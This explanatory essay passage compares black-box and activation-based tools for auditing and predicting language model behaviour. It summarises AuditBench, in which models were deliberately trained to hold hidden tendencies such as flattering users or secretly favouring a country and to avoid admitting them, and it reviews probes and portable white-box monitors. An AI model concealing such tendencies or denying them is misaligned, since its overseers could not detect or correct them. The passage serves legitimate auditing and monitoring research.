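Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, compared outside and inside tools for a different purpose, identifying tendencies that a model hides. They trained each of 56 language models to have one of 14 unwanted tendencies, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country, and to avoid admitting it. An auditing agent, itself a language model, then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its tendency. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

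The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best outside tool, in which another AI wrote many varied texts for the model to continue. Inside tools helped with only some models. For models that had learned their tendency by reading documents about it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat to 46.9% with inside tools. Inside tools made little difference for models that had learned from example conversations, and one inside tool lowered the agent's success rate across all the models to 22.3%.

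These figures depend on the agent as well as the tools. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, sometimes used a tool too little or drew the wrong conclusion from useful evidence. Newer models have surpassed it, and a more skilled investigator might learn more from the same activations.

The study is about propensities, so it doesn't show whether inside tools help to predict which tasks a model can do. But it suggests that if the manager suspects a bad habit, she should first try talking to the model. The agent could identify some tendencies reliably this way alone, because they appeared in ordinary replies. Inventing missing flat numbers is probably a habit of this kind.

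### What inside access costs

The first difficulty is collecting enough data. Huang and colleagues trained their ordinary probes on about 2,000 examples for most tasks, half of them wrong answers. If a system fails on 5% of the manager's letters, she would need about 20,000 letters to collect 1,000 failures, which would take more than five years at 300 letters a month. The mechanism check learns only from successes, and she could collect 1,000 of those in under four months. But somebody would first have to work out how the model turns a letter into a work order, which nobody has done.

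Running the predictor also takes computing time. A probe adds almost none if the model is already running, because it reuses numbers the model has computed anyway. The mechanism check has to run the model again for every solved example it patches, and Campos and colleagues used 16 such examples for each program. Huang and colleagues left the check out when they tested a model with 70 billion weights, because it would have needed too much computing.

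When the model changes, an ordinary probe becomes useless because the new model's activations mean something different. The developer has to collect new marked answers, choose a layer again and test the new probe. Bakker and Louizos (2026) avoid much of this work in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. They describe each input by how close its activations are to those of a few hundred fixed examples, much as someone might describe a location by its distance from landmarks. Activations differ between models, but the examples stay the same, so a probe trained on one model can work on another.

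They tested this on mathematics problems, predicting from the first 128 tokens of a solution whether it would end up correct. A probe trained on the same model had an AUROC of 0.818, and one borrowed from another model had 0.780. Since guessing scores 0.5, the borrowed probe kept 0.280 / 0.318, or 88%, of the advantage over guessing. Borrowed probes kept an average of at least 85% for each kind of task. But when they applied a borrowed probe to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the AUROC was only 0.524. A probe trained on that model's own answers reached about 0.785, so the model did contain information that the borrowed probe failed to detect. Without marked answers from GPT-OSS-20B, a developer would have had no warning that the borrowed probe didn't work on it.

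Measuring a few general properties of the activations, without using marked answers, would take much less work. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how certain each of eight models became about the next word and, in two ways, how widely its activations spread out. It then compared these three measures with scores on three benchmarks. All nine correlations were negative, ranging from −0.32 to −0.75, but only one was statistically significant. Even if none of the measures were related to the scores, nine independent comparisons would produce at least one significant result 37% of the time. Eight models are too few to rule out a real connection, but so far a model's scores on other benchmarks are a better-tested guide.

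Whether better predictions are worth these costs depends on the number of tasks. The earlier estimate for o1 on new benchmarks used an AUROC of 0.71 and gave a gain of about 125 units from 1,000 tasks. If inside access raised the AUROC by 0.04, as it did for Qwen3-Coder compared with the best method that ignored causes, the gain would rise to about 180 units on the same assumptions. For the manager, the extra 55 units would be worth as much staff time as 55 correct work orders, spread over more than three months, which wouldn't pay for a researcher. A company that handles a million such tasks a month would gain about 55,000 extra units monthly, and it would probably have the weights already.
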